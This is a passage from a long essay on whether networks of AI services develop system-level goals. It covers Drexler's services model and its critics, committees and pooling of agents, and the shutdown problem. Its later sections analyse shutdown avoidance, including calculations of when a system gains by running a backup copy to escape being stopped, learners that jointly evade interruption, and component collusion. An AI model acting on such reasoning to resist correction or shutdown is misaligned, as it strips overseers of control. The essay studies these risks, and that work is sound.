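Together, the two buy more of whichever resource costs more. On Monday they could have had Tuesday's combination for 21 of their 24 credits, so a single buyer would have to prefer Monday's. But on Tuesday they could have had Monday's combination for 21 credits and didn't buy it. No utility function that rises when both resources increase fits both days' purchases.

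In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a population of perfectly rational consumers can produce almost any pattern of total demand, leaving aside prices close to zero. The pattern only has to vary continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and balance the value of what people buy and sell. Individual rationality therefore puts very few restrictions on how a market behaves.

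In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman used this result to argue against modelling a whole economy as one representative consumer. He added that even if such a consumer makes the same choices as the market, it may prefer one situation to another when every real consumer prefers the other.

The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often it does. If all the services would spend an extra credit in the same way, whatever their budgets, they would have a representative. But a developer who has checked only that each service is rational cannot assume that the total behaves like one rational buyer.

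*Why Subagents?* attributes the lack of a representative agent to the distribution of wealth, which an outside observer may not see. If the renderer had 18 credits on Monday and the archiver 6, they would together buy 6 hours and 12 units of storage instead of 9 hours and 6 units, even though the prices and the total budget are the same.

### The dispute over committees

Wentworth concluded that a system could be unexploitable even if it is not a single maximiser. His model is a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. No series of changes can return such a committee to its starting point at a loss, because no member ever accepts a change for the worse. He also argued that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles.

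Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as the example. They have to share a pizza, and the topping gives each of them the following utility:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. However, Wentworth would veto a change from either topping to anchovy, and Lorell would veto a change from anchovy to either topping, so the committee has no preference between anchovy and the other two. If having no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other. But both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee has no utility function.

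The two could do better by signing a contract in which Wentworth gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell gives up his on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, and their average utilities are 1.5 for Wentworth and 2 for Lorell. With the contract, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5, because they eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

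If they were three times as likely to start with anchovy, this contract would lower Lorell's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw in advance. If Lorell's promise applies with probability 1/3, the amount of anchovy again stays the same and both gain 0.25.

With both promises in force, the committee acts on a single ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell claim that any group with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to sign contracts like these until a utility function describes the group. They add that if a market has no representative agent, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

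This argument is informal and has several acknowledged weaknesses. For example, two members who expect different offers may not find terms that suit them both. The argument also depends on the members having vetoes. If a system lacks a preference only because it has too little information to compare two options, there may be no members to sign a contract.

### Would myopic members sign?

Wentworth and Lorell notice that their members are only partly myopic. When an offer arrives, each member considers only whether the new topping is better than the current one, but the members sign the contract for the sake of later offers.

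Consistently myopic members would have no reason to sign, because signing changes nothing at that moment. They would also have no reason to keep a promise. When offered anchovy, Wentworth would lose 1 by accepting, and the pepperoni he might get later would not count. Members whose objectives extend to the end of an episode could sign if all the offers came within that episode.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might also get the same result by adjusting the members' preferences in advance. Training a whole pipeline on its final output would be one way to do this.

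Immediate payments could produce the same ranking as the contract without requiring either of them to look ahead. A change from mushroom to anchovy lowers Wentworth's utility by 1 and raises Lorell's by 2. If each credit were worth one unit of utility to both, Lorell could pay Wentworth 1.5 credits and both would be better off at once. For a change from anchovy to pepperoni, Wentworth could pay Lorell. They would then accept any change that raised the sum of their utilities, which is 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage.

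So the contract argument gives little reason to expect separately built myopic components to merge into one agent by themselves, but more reason to expect this if they can pay one another or if someone trains them together.

### When every member gains from joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when several agents can combine so that all of them benefit. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the assumption that it favours the outcomes it predicts. An agent's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), where Pᵢ(o) is the probability it gives to o. The combined agent has the distribution

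P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … / Z,

where the weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a logarithmic pool. A member gains if its average utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

If there are only two possible outcomes, two members that disagree cannot both gain. Suppose one member gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 0.79. Both members favour this outcome, so the member at 0.6 gains and the member at 0.9 loses.

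With three outcomes, both members can gain. Suppose two members each give outcome A a probability of 0.9, but one gives B 0.08 and C 0.02, while the other gives B 0.02 and C 0.08. The pool raises the probability of A, on which they agree, to about 0.918 and splits the rest evenly, giving B and C about 0.041 each. Each member's average utility, in natural logarithms, rises from −0.375 to −0.360.

A simple average of the two distributions would leave A at 0.9 and reduce both members' utility to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging, even with unequal weights, can never benefit one member without harming another. Averaging this way amounts to choosing a dictator at random, and the simulated countries failed to act as single agents under that rule.

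Lee and colleagues prove that under logarithmic pooling, some sets of agents cannot all gain, whatever weights they use. Also, if a member is itself made of smaller agents, it can gain from joining while one of its parts loses. For example, a department might benefit from a merger while one of its teams is left worse off.

The model fits some components less well than others. The shop's forecaster, for example, predicts that customers will buy 45 cartons of milk but does nothing to make them buy that many. The pool also exists whether or not its members gain from it, so the results concern whether a combination is stable rather than whether a given network is one agent. Lee and colleagues add that the members in their model need not correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network.

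### Relations between levels

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks there is still no general theory of agents made of other agents. He sets out what such a theory would need in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the language model Claude. Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two rival companies, but we have no equally good theory of how a company relates to its departments. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which he co-founded, describes the aim as a "vertical game theory".

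Kulveit wants a theory that treats the whole as the same type of mathematical object as its parts, so that it can be applied again at the next level up. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs and be able to describe conflicts between levels. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, does not meet the first condition, because it starts with agents and usually ends with a decision or a contract rather than another agent.

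In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of a cult that takes agency away from its members. The members approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match the cult's aims, so comparing utility functions would reveal no conflict. He thinks the best existing model of influence in both directions is the relation between a market and its traders, but his research group finds that such models allow too narrow a range of interactions.

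Logarithmic pooling meets Kulveit's first condition because pooling distributions produces another distribution. The test for collective agents that Jørgensen and colleagues published later also meets it, because it replaces several agents with one. But neither describes a whole that tries to change its parts, as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal. An orchestrator that rewrites its workers' prompts might do something similar. A network that is an assembly today could then become more like one agent, even if nobody replaced its components.

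### Coherent in one domain

These failures need not affect everything a system does. Wentworth and Lorell disagree only about pairs of toppings that include anchovy, so when anchovy is not on the menu, their committee behaves exactly like one agent with one utility function.

The two programs that chase each other between data centres could still behave coherently in another respect. If each also restores the other's copy of the data after a failure, the goal of keeping two working copies will predict what they do after a disk fails, but not which centre the copies are in next week. Similarly, three evaluators could vote consistently on how many cartons of milk to order, because the options lie along a scale, while their votes on which supplier to use form a cycle.

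A composite can therefore be coherent in one domain and only a collection of components in the rest. Finding that a network reliably pursues one outcome is good evidence about how it will respond when something disturbs that outcome. It is much weaker evidence about how the network will respond when an operator tries to replace a component or shut it down, because the components' objectives may fit together in the first case but conflict, or not apply, in the second.

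## Whether a network of bounded services can have a goal of its own

A network of AI services might steer towards some outcome, at least in one domain, even if Drexler is right that the network isn't a single utility-maximising agent. Whether that outcome would be the network's own goal depends on what "own" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three senses of "own"

A system's goal is unheld if no component has it as an objective. It is unassigned if nobody gave it to the system. It is persistent if the system keeps pursuing it after the operator changes the specification.

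A system can pursue a goal that none of its components holds, even when a designer assigned that goal and can change it. The actor-critic pair pursues reward, which is neither program's objective. The designer chose the reward and built the pair to get it. If the designer starts rewarding something else, the critic's predictions change, and the actor's behavior changes with them.

The two services that crowd onto server A minimise a quantity that no component holds as a goal and nobody assigned. If their operator wrote "minimise total cost" in the specification, both would stay on A, because neither service reads the specification. This is a weak kind of persistence, like that of a lamp that stays on when someone flips a switch that isn't wired to it. Persistence is stronger when the system undoes the change. Suppose an operator once told a network to keep its monthly bill under £500, and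 several services saved copies of that limit and now restore it whenever someone raises it. This goal is persistent in the stronger sense, even though somebody assigned it and the components hold it.

An operator who reads every component's objective will miss a goal that no component holds, and reading the record of instructions won't reveal a goal that nobody assigned. A persistent goal may be easy to find, but new instructions won't remove it.

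### Drexler's argument

Drexler set out his case in *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. He has since developed it in several essays, including *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of his articles. The argument has three premises:

1. AI services do bounded tasks.
2. People set those tasks and revise them.
3. Joining services together does not by itself create an agent.

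He concludes that AI could become extremely capable across a very wide range of work without any unified agent.

Drexler bases the first premise partly on efficiency. A developer who optimises a system for one task, and takes computing costs into account, will strip out whatever the task doesn't need, much as a racing car is built without room for a busload of passengers. If the objective is also limited in time and scope, the system gets no reward for distant effects.

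Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, adds an argument from selection. Evolution selects organisms that survive and reproduce, so survival underlies everything else an animal does. AI developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks and designs that perform well, and neither criterion rewards self-preservation. He expects this to usually produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or role.

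The second premise draws on how organisations run large projects. In this arrangement, several models propose competing plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out pieces of it within fixed budgets, and monitors report the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler earlier called this arrangement an open agency. He points out that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way without any one person understanding the whole project.

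On the third premise, he observes that services often work against one another, as a proposer and a critic do, and that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. Clients can also choose between competing services, and modeling all the services as one agent leaves out that choice. He therefore finds it strange to think that services would "necessarily or naturally collapse into utility-maximizing AI agents".

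By that wording, the collapse is not inevitable, but it may still be possible. The same report accepts that people could build a unified agent out of services, says that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern", and calls for more study of how to avoid it. He and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how likely such behaviour is and what would produce it.

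### How much the bounds on a service achieve

In an online discussion of the report, Wei Dai complained that "service" is too broad, because it includes not only image classifiers but also strategic planners and AI researchers, which are hard to tell apart from a general agent. He thought "AGI" was clearer, since it means something close to a maximiser of expected utility. Rohin Shah replied that this definition, taken literally, fits any behaviour. He added that people might mean a system that pursues long-term goals, but he didn't know how to make that precise either. If neither term is precise, we learn little about what a component will do by calling it a service.

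Language models have also weakened the argument from efficiency. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that its general model of AI development fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from what he had anticipated. In 2019 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. But a language model that translates letters can often plan a route too, and developers use the same model for both jobs. Its prompt and the tools it can reach are then the main things confining it to translation.

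Limits on information are more reliable because, as Drexler notes, a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however the components encode their messages.

Strictly limiting each task doesn't limit how long the series of tasks can continue. The restocking system places one order each evening and could do so for ten years. The first premise rules out a component that plans for those ten years, but it doesn't rule out the orders having a steady effect on the shelf over that time.

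### Who sets the tasks

The investor Peter McCluskey, who is broadly sympathetic to Drexler, examined the second premise by imagining a pizza company that he tries to keep from becoming an agent. At first he makes all the decisions and his cooks follow the recipes exactly. He thinks he could manage a few hundred people this way, although supervising them would take most of his attention.

With thousands of employees, he would have to delegate. He would want the staff to hire people without detailed instructions from him and to judge for themselves how to balance taste against health. He regards a company like this as at least weakly agent-like, though he would still limit its spending on longer-term development to a few per cent of its resources. To build a larger business empire, he would stop managing and invest in many companies, using rules of thumb that reward them for maximising their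 discounted future profits. This step clearly breaks Drexler's limits, because he would no longer set any bounded tasks.

The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because employees bring their own plans and ambitions to work. Drexler argues that AI components can be more stable and easier to steer than people for this reason. But the pizza company changes because supervision takes attention, and an operator has to supervise AI services too. Drexler proposes having AI systems criticise the plans and explain the trade-offs to the people who choose. This should reduce the attention needed, as long as those people still understand enough to reject the advice.

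Competition could make delegation harder to resist. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that an AI that acts is often more valuable than one that advises. In high-frequency trading, for example, people are too slow to approve each trade, and investors want profits more than advice.

McCluskey thinks there are usually safer ways to get the same benefit. A trading firm could finish all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before switching the program on. It could also build a program that optimizes only the next number it outputs, which would make the program a myopic component. A separate process, with people involved, could then improve the program.

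McCluskey finds chess less reassuring. For about a decade, people and chess programs worked together in a way that fitted the services model fairly well, but then the people became mostly a liability. Chess tests only part of the premise, because the human partner helped choose moves but never decided what counted as winning, so removing the human left the goal unchanged. Even so, he expects similar pressure to remove people who check whether an AI's decisions are acceptable, since they would make mistakes too.

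In his report, Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones and argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand the strategic ones to AI systems. He also argues that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps. If he is right, people will continue to choose the main objectives. But a service network also makes thousands of small decisions, such as which service answers which message, and together these can push the system in a direction nobody chose.

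### What joining services can do

The third premise is true as Drexler states it. But the actor-critic pair is a counterexample to the stronger claim that joining services never creates a system-level goal.

Drexler's point about clients shows that modeling the network as one agent leaves something out, just as modeling the actor and critic as one agent does. But a model that is useless for one question can still be accurate for another. A supplier can correctly expect a company to look for lower prices, even if outsiders can contact each department separately.

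*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also addresses the worry that components might collude towards an improper shared goal. Drexler would prevent this by giving components opposing roles, training them differently and limiting their communication. His 2019 report adds that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes.

These measures are meant to prevent collusion between components. The actor and critic give the system its goal without any agreement about the outcome, so a rule against agreements would not remove that goal.

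How developers train the services may matter more than how the services communicate. One participant in the online discussions conjectured that a network of services is equivalent to some utility-maximising agent if developers train the whole network together on one objective, as they would a single neural network. There would be a spectrum between that case and a set of separately built services, with developers training some groups of services together.

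Shah's objection applies to this conjecture too. A more useful version would claim that the training objective predicts what the network does in new situations, but training does not guarantee this. Drexler accepts that developers can train systems this way within his model. He describes the method as powerful but bounded in scope, and thinks the best way to get broad abilities is to combine narrower ones.

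### From "needs no agent" to "will have no agent"

The argument's conclusion is about what is possible, but several of the objections are forecasts. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) broadly agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single AI does, but he thinks Drexler probably underestimates how far the services will converge on something like one goal-directed agent. If he is right, the services model might accurately describe the first stage of AI development but not the most dangerous one.

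Ngo also argues that a system will be very uncompetitive if people must understand each module's role and how the modules interact. McCluskey doesn't accept this as a general rule, because a system that people understand is easier to debug and build on. But he is unwilling to bet that this advantage will be enough. On mildly optimistic assumptions about how responsible the leading developers are, he expects human-level services to arrive a few months to a decade before human-level AI with broad goals.

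Drexler says that AI has continued to move in the direction he described, with systems of many components becoming dominant. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), from the newsletter Import AI, similarly credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. This counts against anyone who expected a single agent to come first, but not against Ngo, who also expected the services to come first.

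Another objection is that some people will want an agent even if services can do all the useful work. A commenter on the report pointed out that someone who just wants more money would value an AI that could earn it by any means with very little supervision. The report itself warns that services could help people build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a critical forum comment, quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". His argument is therefore compatible with a world with both service networks and agents, and operators cannot rely on it to be sure which of the two they have.

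### Where in a network a goal could sit

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, whose thinking owes much to Drexler, divide agency into four parts that can come from different places:

- goals: what the agent is trying to achieve
- implementation capacity: the means to act in the world
- situational awareness: the knowledge of the world that matters for the goals
- planning capacity: the ability to choose actions that serve the goals, given that knowledge and the actions available

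Someone who wants a cup of tea usually has the goal, an understanding of the situation, a plan and the ability to carry it out. But these parts can also be split between people. A patient can provide the goal and take the tablets at home, while a doctor provides the diagnosis and the plan. A public company, as a legal entity, has the goal of maximising shareholder value and relies on its board to decide how. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call the connections between such parts "scaffolding".

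Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe planning capacity as a function that takes a goal and a description of the situation and returns an action. Such a function doesn't need a goal of its own. For example, someone choosing better locks can work out how to break into a house without wanting to break in. But they warn that developers might struggle to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goal, which could then distort its plans.

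This division suggests where to look for a goal in a network. In a hypothetical support desk, a sorter labels each customer's message easy or hard, a writer drafts answers, and a form service asks for further details. A clerk closes a case when the customer confirms that the problem is solved or doesn't reply for three days. A planner, which is a language model, divides up each day's work, and its notes go into a shared memory.

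The most obvious place to look for the network's goal is its specification, which might be "solve customers' problems". The operator assigns this goal and can change it by editing the text.

An engineer might have added "keep the queue short" to the planner's prompt during a busy month and forgotten about it. The planner would continue to sacrifice quality for speed after the operator changed the specification, so the goal would persist even though a person assigned it and a component holds it.

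A goal can form in shared memory without anyone intending it. One day's planner might write "sending forms keeps the queue short" as an observation, and the next day's planner might treat it as advice. A replacement planner would read the same note. Drexler points out in his report that digital systems can keep memory separate from the components that perform tasks. An operator can therefore inspect or clear the memory, but only if the operator knows which memory the services use.

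The routing rules are the least obvious place to look for a goal. A rule that sends every hard message to the form service mentions no goal, but some customers will give up when they see the form, and the clerk will close their cases after three days. If the system had a goal of discouraging these customers, no single component would hold it, because the goal would depend on the rule, the form and the clerk together.

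An operator can test these possibilities by changing one place at a time. If the desk still favours a short queue after the operator rewrites the specification and the prompt, but stops when the operator clears the memory, then the memory was helping to sustain the goal. But if the prompt and the memory each sustain the same goal, removing either one may have no visible effect, so the operator also has to test changes in combination.

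### Selection among fixed parts

A routing rule can come to serve an unstated goal without anyone intending it if operators try several arrangements and keep the one that scores best.

Suppose the support desk receives 100 cases a week, 60 easy and 40 hard. The writer solves 90 per cent of the easy ones and 25 per cent of the hard ones, and customers with unsolved problems keep writing in, so their cases stay open. The operator tries a second arrangement in which customers with hard problems must fill in a form first. Half of them give up, and the writer handles the remaining cases as before.

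| | Everything goes to the writer | Hard cases get a form first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases solved | 54 | 54 |
| Hard cases solved | 10 | 5 |
| Cases closed because the customer gave up | 0 | 20 |
| Total closed | 64 | 79 |

If the operator compares the arrangements by cases closed, the form does better, with 79 to 64, although the desk solves 59 problems instead of 64. Nobody retrained a component, and every service does the same job as before. But nobody asked for an arrangement that discourages people with hard problems, as this one does.

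The winning arrangement is not much of an agent by itself. If customers began using software that filled in forms automatically, hardly anyone would give up, and the desk would keep sending forms that no longer served their purpose. An operator who kept comparing arrangements might then find that asking customers to telephone works as well as the forms once did. The larger system, which includes the operator's comparisons, does adapt when its current method stops working. Kenton and colleagues similarly counted a training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy.

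No component holds the goal of discouraging customers, and no one assigned it, although a person did choose the score. The goal would persist even if the operator rewrote the specification to say that solving problems matters more than closing cases, as long as the routing stayed the same and the operator still compared arrangements by cases closed. To change such a system's goal, the operator has to change the score. Counting only confirmed solutions, for example, would reverse the result at the next comparison, because 64 is more than 59.

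Selection can keep only what somebody tries. If a fraction p of all possible arrangements has some property, the chance of finding at least one of them among n arrangements chosen at random is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one arrangement in a thousand has a property, the chance of finding it is about 2 per cent in 20 trials and 63 per cent in 1,000. An operator who compares a few hand-made arrangements might easily find the form by chance, but is unlikely to find a network that prepares for next month's comparison. Automated search could find much rarer arrangements, especially if each round started from the previous winner. *Optimas* already searches for the component settings that maximise one overall score.

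Some other kinds of selection also act on designed things that don't change. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical study of natural selection and AI, gives the example of computer viruses. People design them and many never mutate, but the most infectious ones survive. This example doesn't show that selection among networks of AI services would produce a system-level goal.

Drexler gives the example of social media algorithms that companies optimised for engagement scores, and that produced addiction and polarisation even though they did what they were selected to do. In his *Book Review* of the 2019 report, Scott Alexander passes on a related worry that AI services will be better at measurable tasks, such as maximising clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users real value. However, social media systems also learn from their users, so their effects can't be attributed to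 the arrangement of fixed parts.

Drexler compares the selection of AI systems to the breeding of domestic animals, since people keep the systems that seem useful. He expects this selection to favour systems that please people in harmful ways over agents that fight to survive. He allows that goal-directed behaviour can arise from particular conditions and design choices, which he calls contingent agency. He lists economic pressure on AI systems and companies as one cause, and adds the warning "beware!" The support desk fits this description because the pressure comes from a score that people chose and could replace.

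The claim that selection can give a network of fixed services a goal of its own therefore still rests mainly on invented cases and comparisons. To test it directly, researchers could freeze every component and let an automatic search change only the routing to raise a single score. They would then block whichever method the winning network used to raise its score. If the argument is right, the search should find another method when rerun. The frozen network should not find one by itself, unless its components can learn from their shared memory.

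## When a system-wide goal gives a reason to avoid correction

An operator who finds that a service network has a goal of its own will usually want to change the network or stop it. Many AI safety researchers expect a system with a goal to have a reason to prevent either. But they developed their argument for single agents, and a system of myopic components may not meet all of its assumptions.

### The argument for a single agent

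An agent can't achieve its goal after someone has switched it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. Keeping the same goal is useful too, because an agent that adopts a new goal will do less for the old one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, model this argument in three steps: the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. In this model, an agent may choose an action that otherwise serves its goal less well if that action makes its programmers less likely to press the button.

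Let v be the value that the agent gets if it doesn't interfere and nobody presses the button, and let c be the value it gets from shutting down. Interfering costs χ. Without interference, the probability that nobody presses the button is p, and interference raises it by δ. Interfering pays if

δ · (v − χ − c) > p · χ.

The left side is the extra chance of continuing, multiplied by what the agent gains by continuing. The right side is what the agent loses by interfering when nobody would have pressed the button.

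Suppose we treat the restocking system as one agent that gets 10 units of value for each day that ends with twenty cartons on the shelf. There is a 0.2 chance that the owner will permanently stop it tonight. It could remove that chance by running a copy of its four programs on a rented machine, but this would subtract 20 units of value.

If the next 30 days count, a stop would lose 300 units. The expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60, which is more than the 20 needed for the machine, so avoidance is worthwhile. If only the next day counts, the expected loss is just 0.2 × 10 = 2, and avoidance isn't worthwhile. The formula gives the same answers. For 30 days, v is 300, c is 0, p is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, so the left side is 56 and the right side is 16. The difference of 40 equals the expected loss of 60 minus the 20 for the machine.

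The system breaks even at ten days. If the days go on forever with a discount factor of γ per day, the expected loss is 2/(1 − γ), which is more than 20 only if γ is above 0.9.

A designer could try to remove the incentive by rewarding the agent for shutting down. In the 30-day example, a reward of more than 200 would make the rented machine a waste of money, but a reward of more than 300 would give the agent a reason to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues examined a rule that always gives the agent exactly the reward it could have expected from continuing. Such an agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. In their example, it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button if a coin lands tails.

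In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals. Staying on might help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences. The argument therefore needs an assumption about all of the agent's goals and how much each counts.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that objects to interfering.

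### Four conditions for a composite

For the argument to apply to a composite, four things have to be true:

1. Correction would lower the attainment of the system-level goal.
2. The goal reaches past the moment of correction.
3. Information about a coming correction reaches some part that can act on it.
4. Planning or selection ties that part's action to the long-run result.

Conditions 1 and 2 determine whether the system could lose anything by being corrected, and conditions 3 and 4 determine whether any part of it will respond to that threat.

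**A system-wide goal gives a reason to avoid correction only if the correction would make the goal harder to achieve.** If the owner replaced the forecaster with a more accurate one, the shelf would stay closer to twenty cartons, so even a far-sighted agent with the goal of keeping twenty cartons there would have a reason to help. Lowering the target to five would conflict with that goal, but not with the goal of matching whatever number the owner has set, which describes the restocking system better.

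Even a shutdown need not set back a system's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the proposed action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average if the person knows which case it is, because she will stop the robot only when the action is bad. The robot therefore serves its goal better by letting her switch it off.

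The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person sometimes presses the switch by mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have a reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational, because each may have information that the other lacks. Operators of service networks are often in this position, since they see summaries while the components have the details. The problem disappears if the person has all the information the robot has, because she can then safely decide alone.

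**A system-level goal gives a reason to avoid correction only if the goal extends past the correction.** If the goal concerns only the state of the shelf today, a shutdown after closing time doesn't affect it. A component could know about the shutdown months in advance and still have no reason to prevent it.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a composite's goal reaches. The restocking system might have one goal for the next 30 days or a new goal each day, and both descriptions can predict the same orders. The predictions differ only when a sacrifice today would help later. For example, a system with a 30-day goal would accept the rented machine for 20 units, but a system with a one-day goal would decline it. The planner searches for the cheapest order that meets tonight's target, so it would decline.

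**Information has to reach a part that can use it.** *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and often takes over to brake. Bob is in the car behind and never takes over. Both cars learn from rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for getting too close to the car ahead. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because Adam doesn't dare to brake when it is close behind him. The small penalty is worth it because neither car then has to slow down. Adam can still take the wheel, but he can't brake safely when snow on the road makes it necessary.

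The information here came from corrections to a different component. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if each car used a learning method that is safe to interrupt when there is only one learner. They propose removing the information by having cars that can detect interruptions leave the affected experiences out of their learning. They prove that this works for simple learners that keep a table of the value of each action. Bob's car had no advance notice of any particular braking, so hiding the date of a planned shutdown may not be enough if the components have learned from earlier shutdowns.

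**Something in the system must connect the action to its long-run result.** Suppose the shop's monitor can read the owner's calendar, which shows that the owner will stop the system on Friday. The monitor could start a copy of the programs on another machine on Thursday. But it checks only whether the programs are running now, so the calendar entry has no effect. Similarly, two services that each choose the cheaper server do not move early when one server is about to shut down.

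The two cars learn to maximise their total reward over time, so Bob's car could accept a small penalty now in return for faster driving later. A car with a discount factor of 0 would keep its distance if the benefit of following closely came only at later steps. The example therefore shows that components that are safe to interrupt separately can avoid interruption together, but it doesn't show that myopic components can.

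Soares and colleagues note that simple programs are easy to switch off, and that problems begin only when an agent is capable enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code. In a composite system, selection among arrangements of components can partly replace considering options.

### Which part does the sum?

A model that treats the restocking system as one agent with a 30-day goal predicts that the system will rent the second machine. That prediction would be wrong because nothing in the system compares 60 with 20. The model would therefore be wrong too, however well it had predicted the orders.

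In the actor-critic pair, the actor gets information about the reward through the critic's predictions. The shop has no such channel, so tonight's decisions are made without information about next month's shelf.

One component could work out the effect of a shutdown if someone gave it that job. An orchestrator instructed to keep the shelf stocked throughout June might well consider what would happen if the system stopped on June 2. If the orchestrator is a capable language model, it could easily do the calculation.

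Prices could also account for the risk of being stopped. Suppose the components held auctions for the right to act, as in the society that Chang and colleagues studied. Ignoring discounting, a system that nobody can stop is worth 300 over the month, while one with a 0.2 chance of being stopped tonight is worth 240. If bids reflected this difference, a component that rented the machine for 20 could sell the resulting situation for up to 60 more. As with a server closure, though, prices would reflect the risk only if the components had experienced shutdowns before.

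Selection can perform the calculation even if no component or price represents it. For example, a chain might have hundreds of shops, half of which have the second machine because an engineer was worried about power cuts. At the start of each month, each shop's manager has a 0.2 chance of stopping the first machine. If the manager stops it, the second machine takes over in shops that have one.

| What head office compares | With a second machine | Without |
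|---|---|---|
| Average over a month | 280 | 240 |
| Best single shop over a month | 280 | 300 |
| Average over the first day | −10 | 8 |

If head office compares monthly averages, it will install second machines in every shop. It will remove them if it judges them by their first day, or if it copies the best single shop, because that shop will be one that was lucky and saved the rent on a second machine. The length of the comparison period acts like a goal's time horizon, although every component still looks only one day ahead.

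In this example, the engineer was thinking about power cuts and head office about milk. Nobody is trying to protect the system from its managers, but the second machine takes over after a manager's decision just as it does after a power cut.

### A cluster that repairs itself

Real software behaves like this too. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of servers, runs each copy of a program in a unit called a Pod. The operator writes a specification that sets the number of copies, for example three. The official documentation page *ReplicaSet* describes a controller that replaces Pods if they are "deleted or terminated for any reason". If an operator deletes one of the three Pods, the controller soon replaces it.

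The controller removes extra Pods as readily as it replaces missing ones, though someone who saw only the replacements might conclude that the cluster was defending itself. If the operator changes the number in the specification from three to one, the controller immediately starts removing two Pods, although they may take a long time to finish closing down. If the number is left at three and an operator creates a fourth Pod by hand with a matching label, the controller adopts it and then terminates a Pod because there are now too many. Deleting the ReplicaSet itself deletes all its Pods by default.

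Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller, a program responsible for one aspect of a cluster, to a thermostat. A cluster has many controllers, which together restart failed programs, replace lost copies and send traffic away from copies that have stopped working.

If the goal is three running copies, deleting a Pod leaves it less fully met, so condition 1 of the four holds. Condition 2 seems to hold too, since the controller keeps restoring the third copy for as long as it runs. Condition 3 fails because the controller only compares the current number of Pods with the specified number. It has no information about future deletions, so if the operator plans to delete a Pod on Tuesday, the controller won't create a spare on Monday.

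It is less clear whether condition 4 holds. The controller doesn't plan, but its designers chose the replacement rule because it keeps programs available in the long run. That choice links the controller's action to a long-run result, much as head office's comparison did for the second machine. The designers also made the controller follow the specification and would presumably have rejected a version that ignored it.

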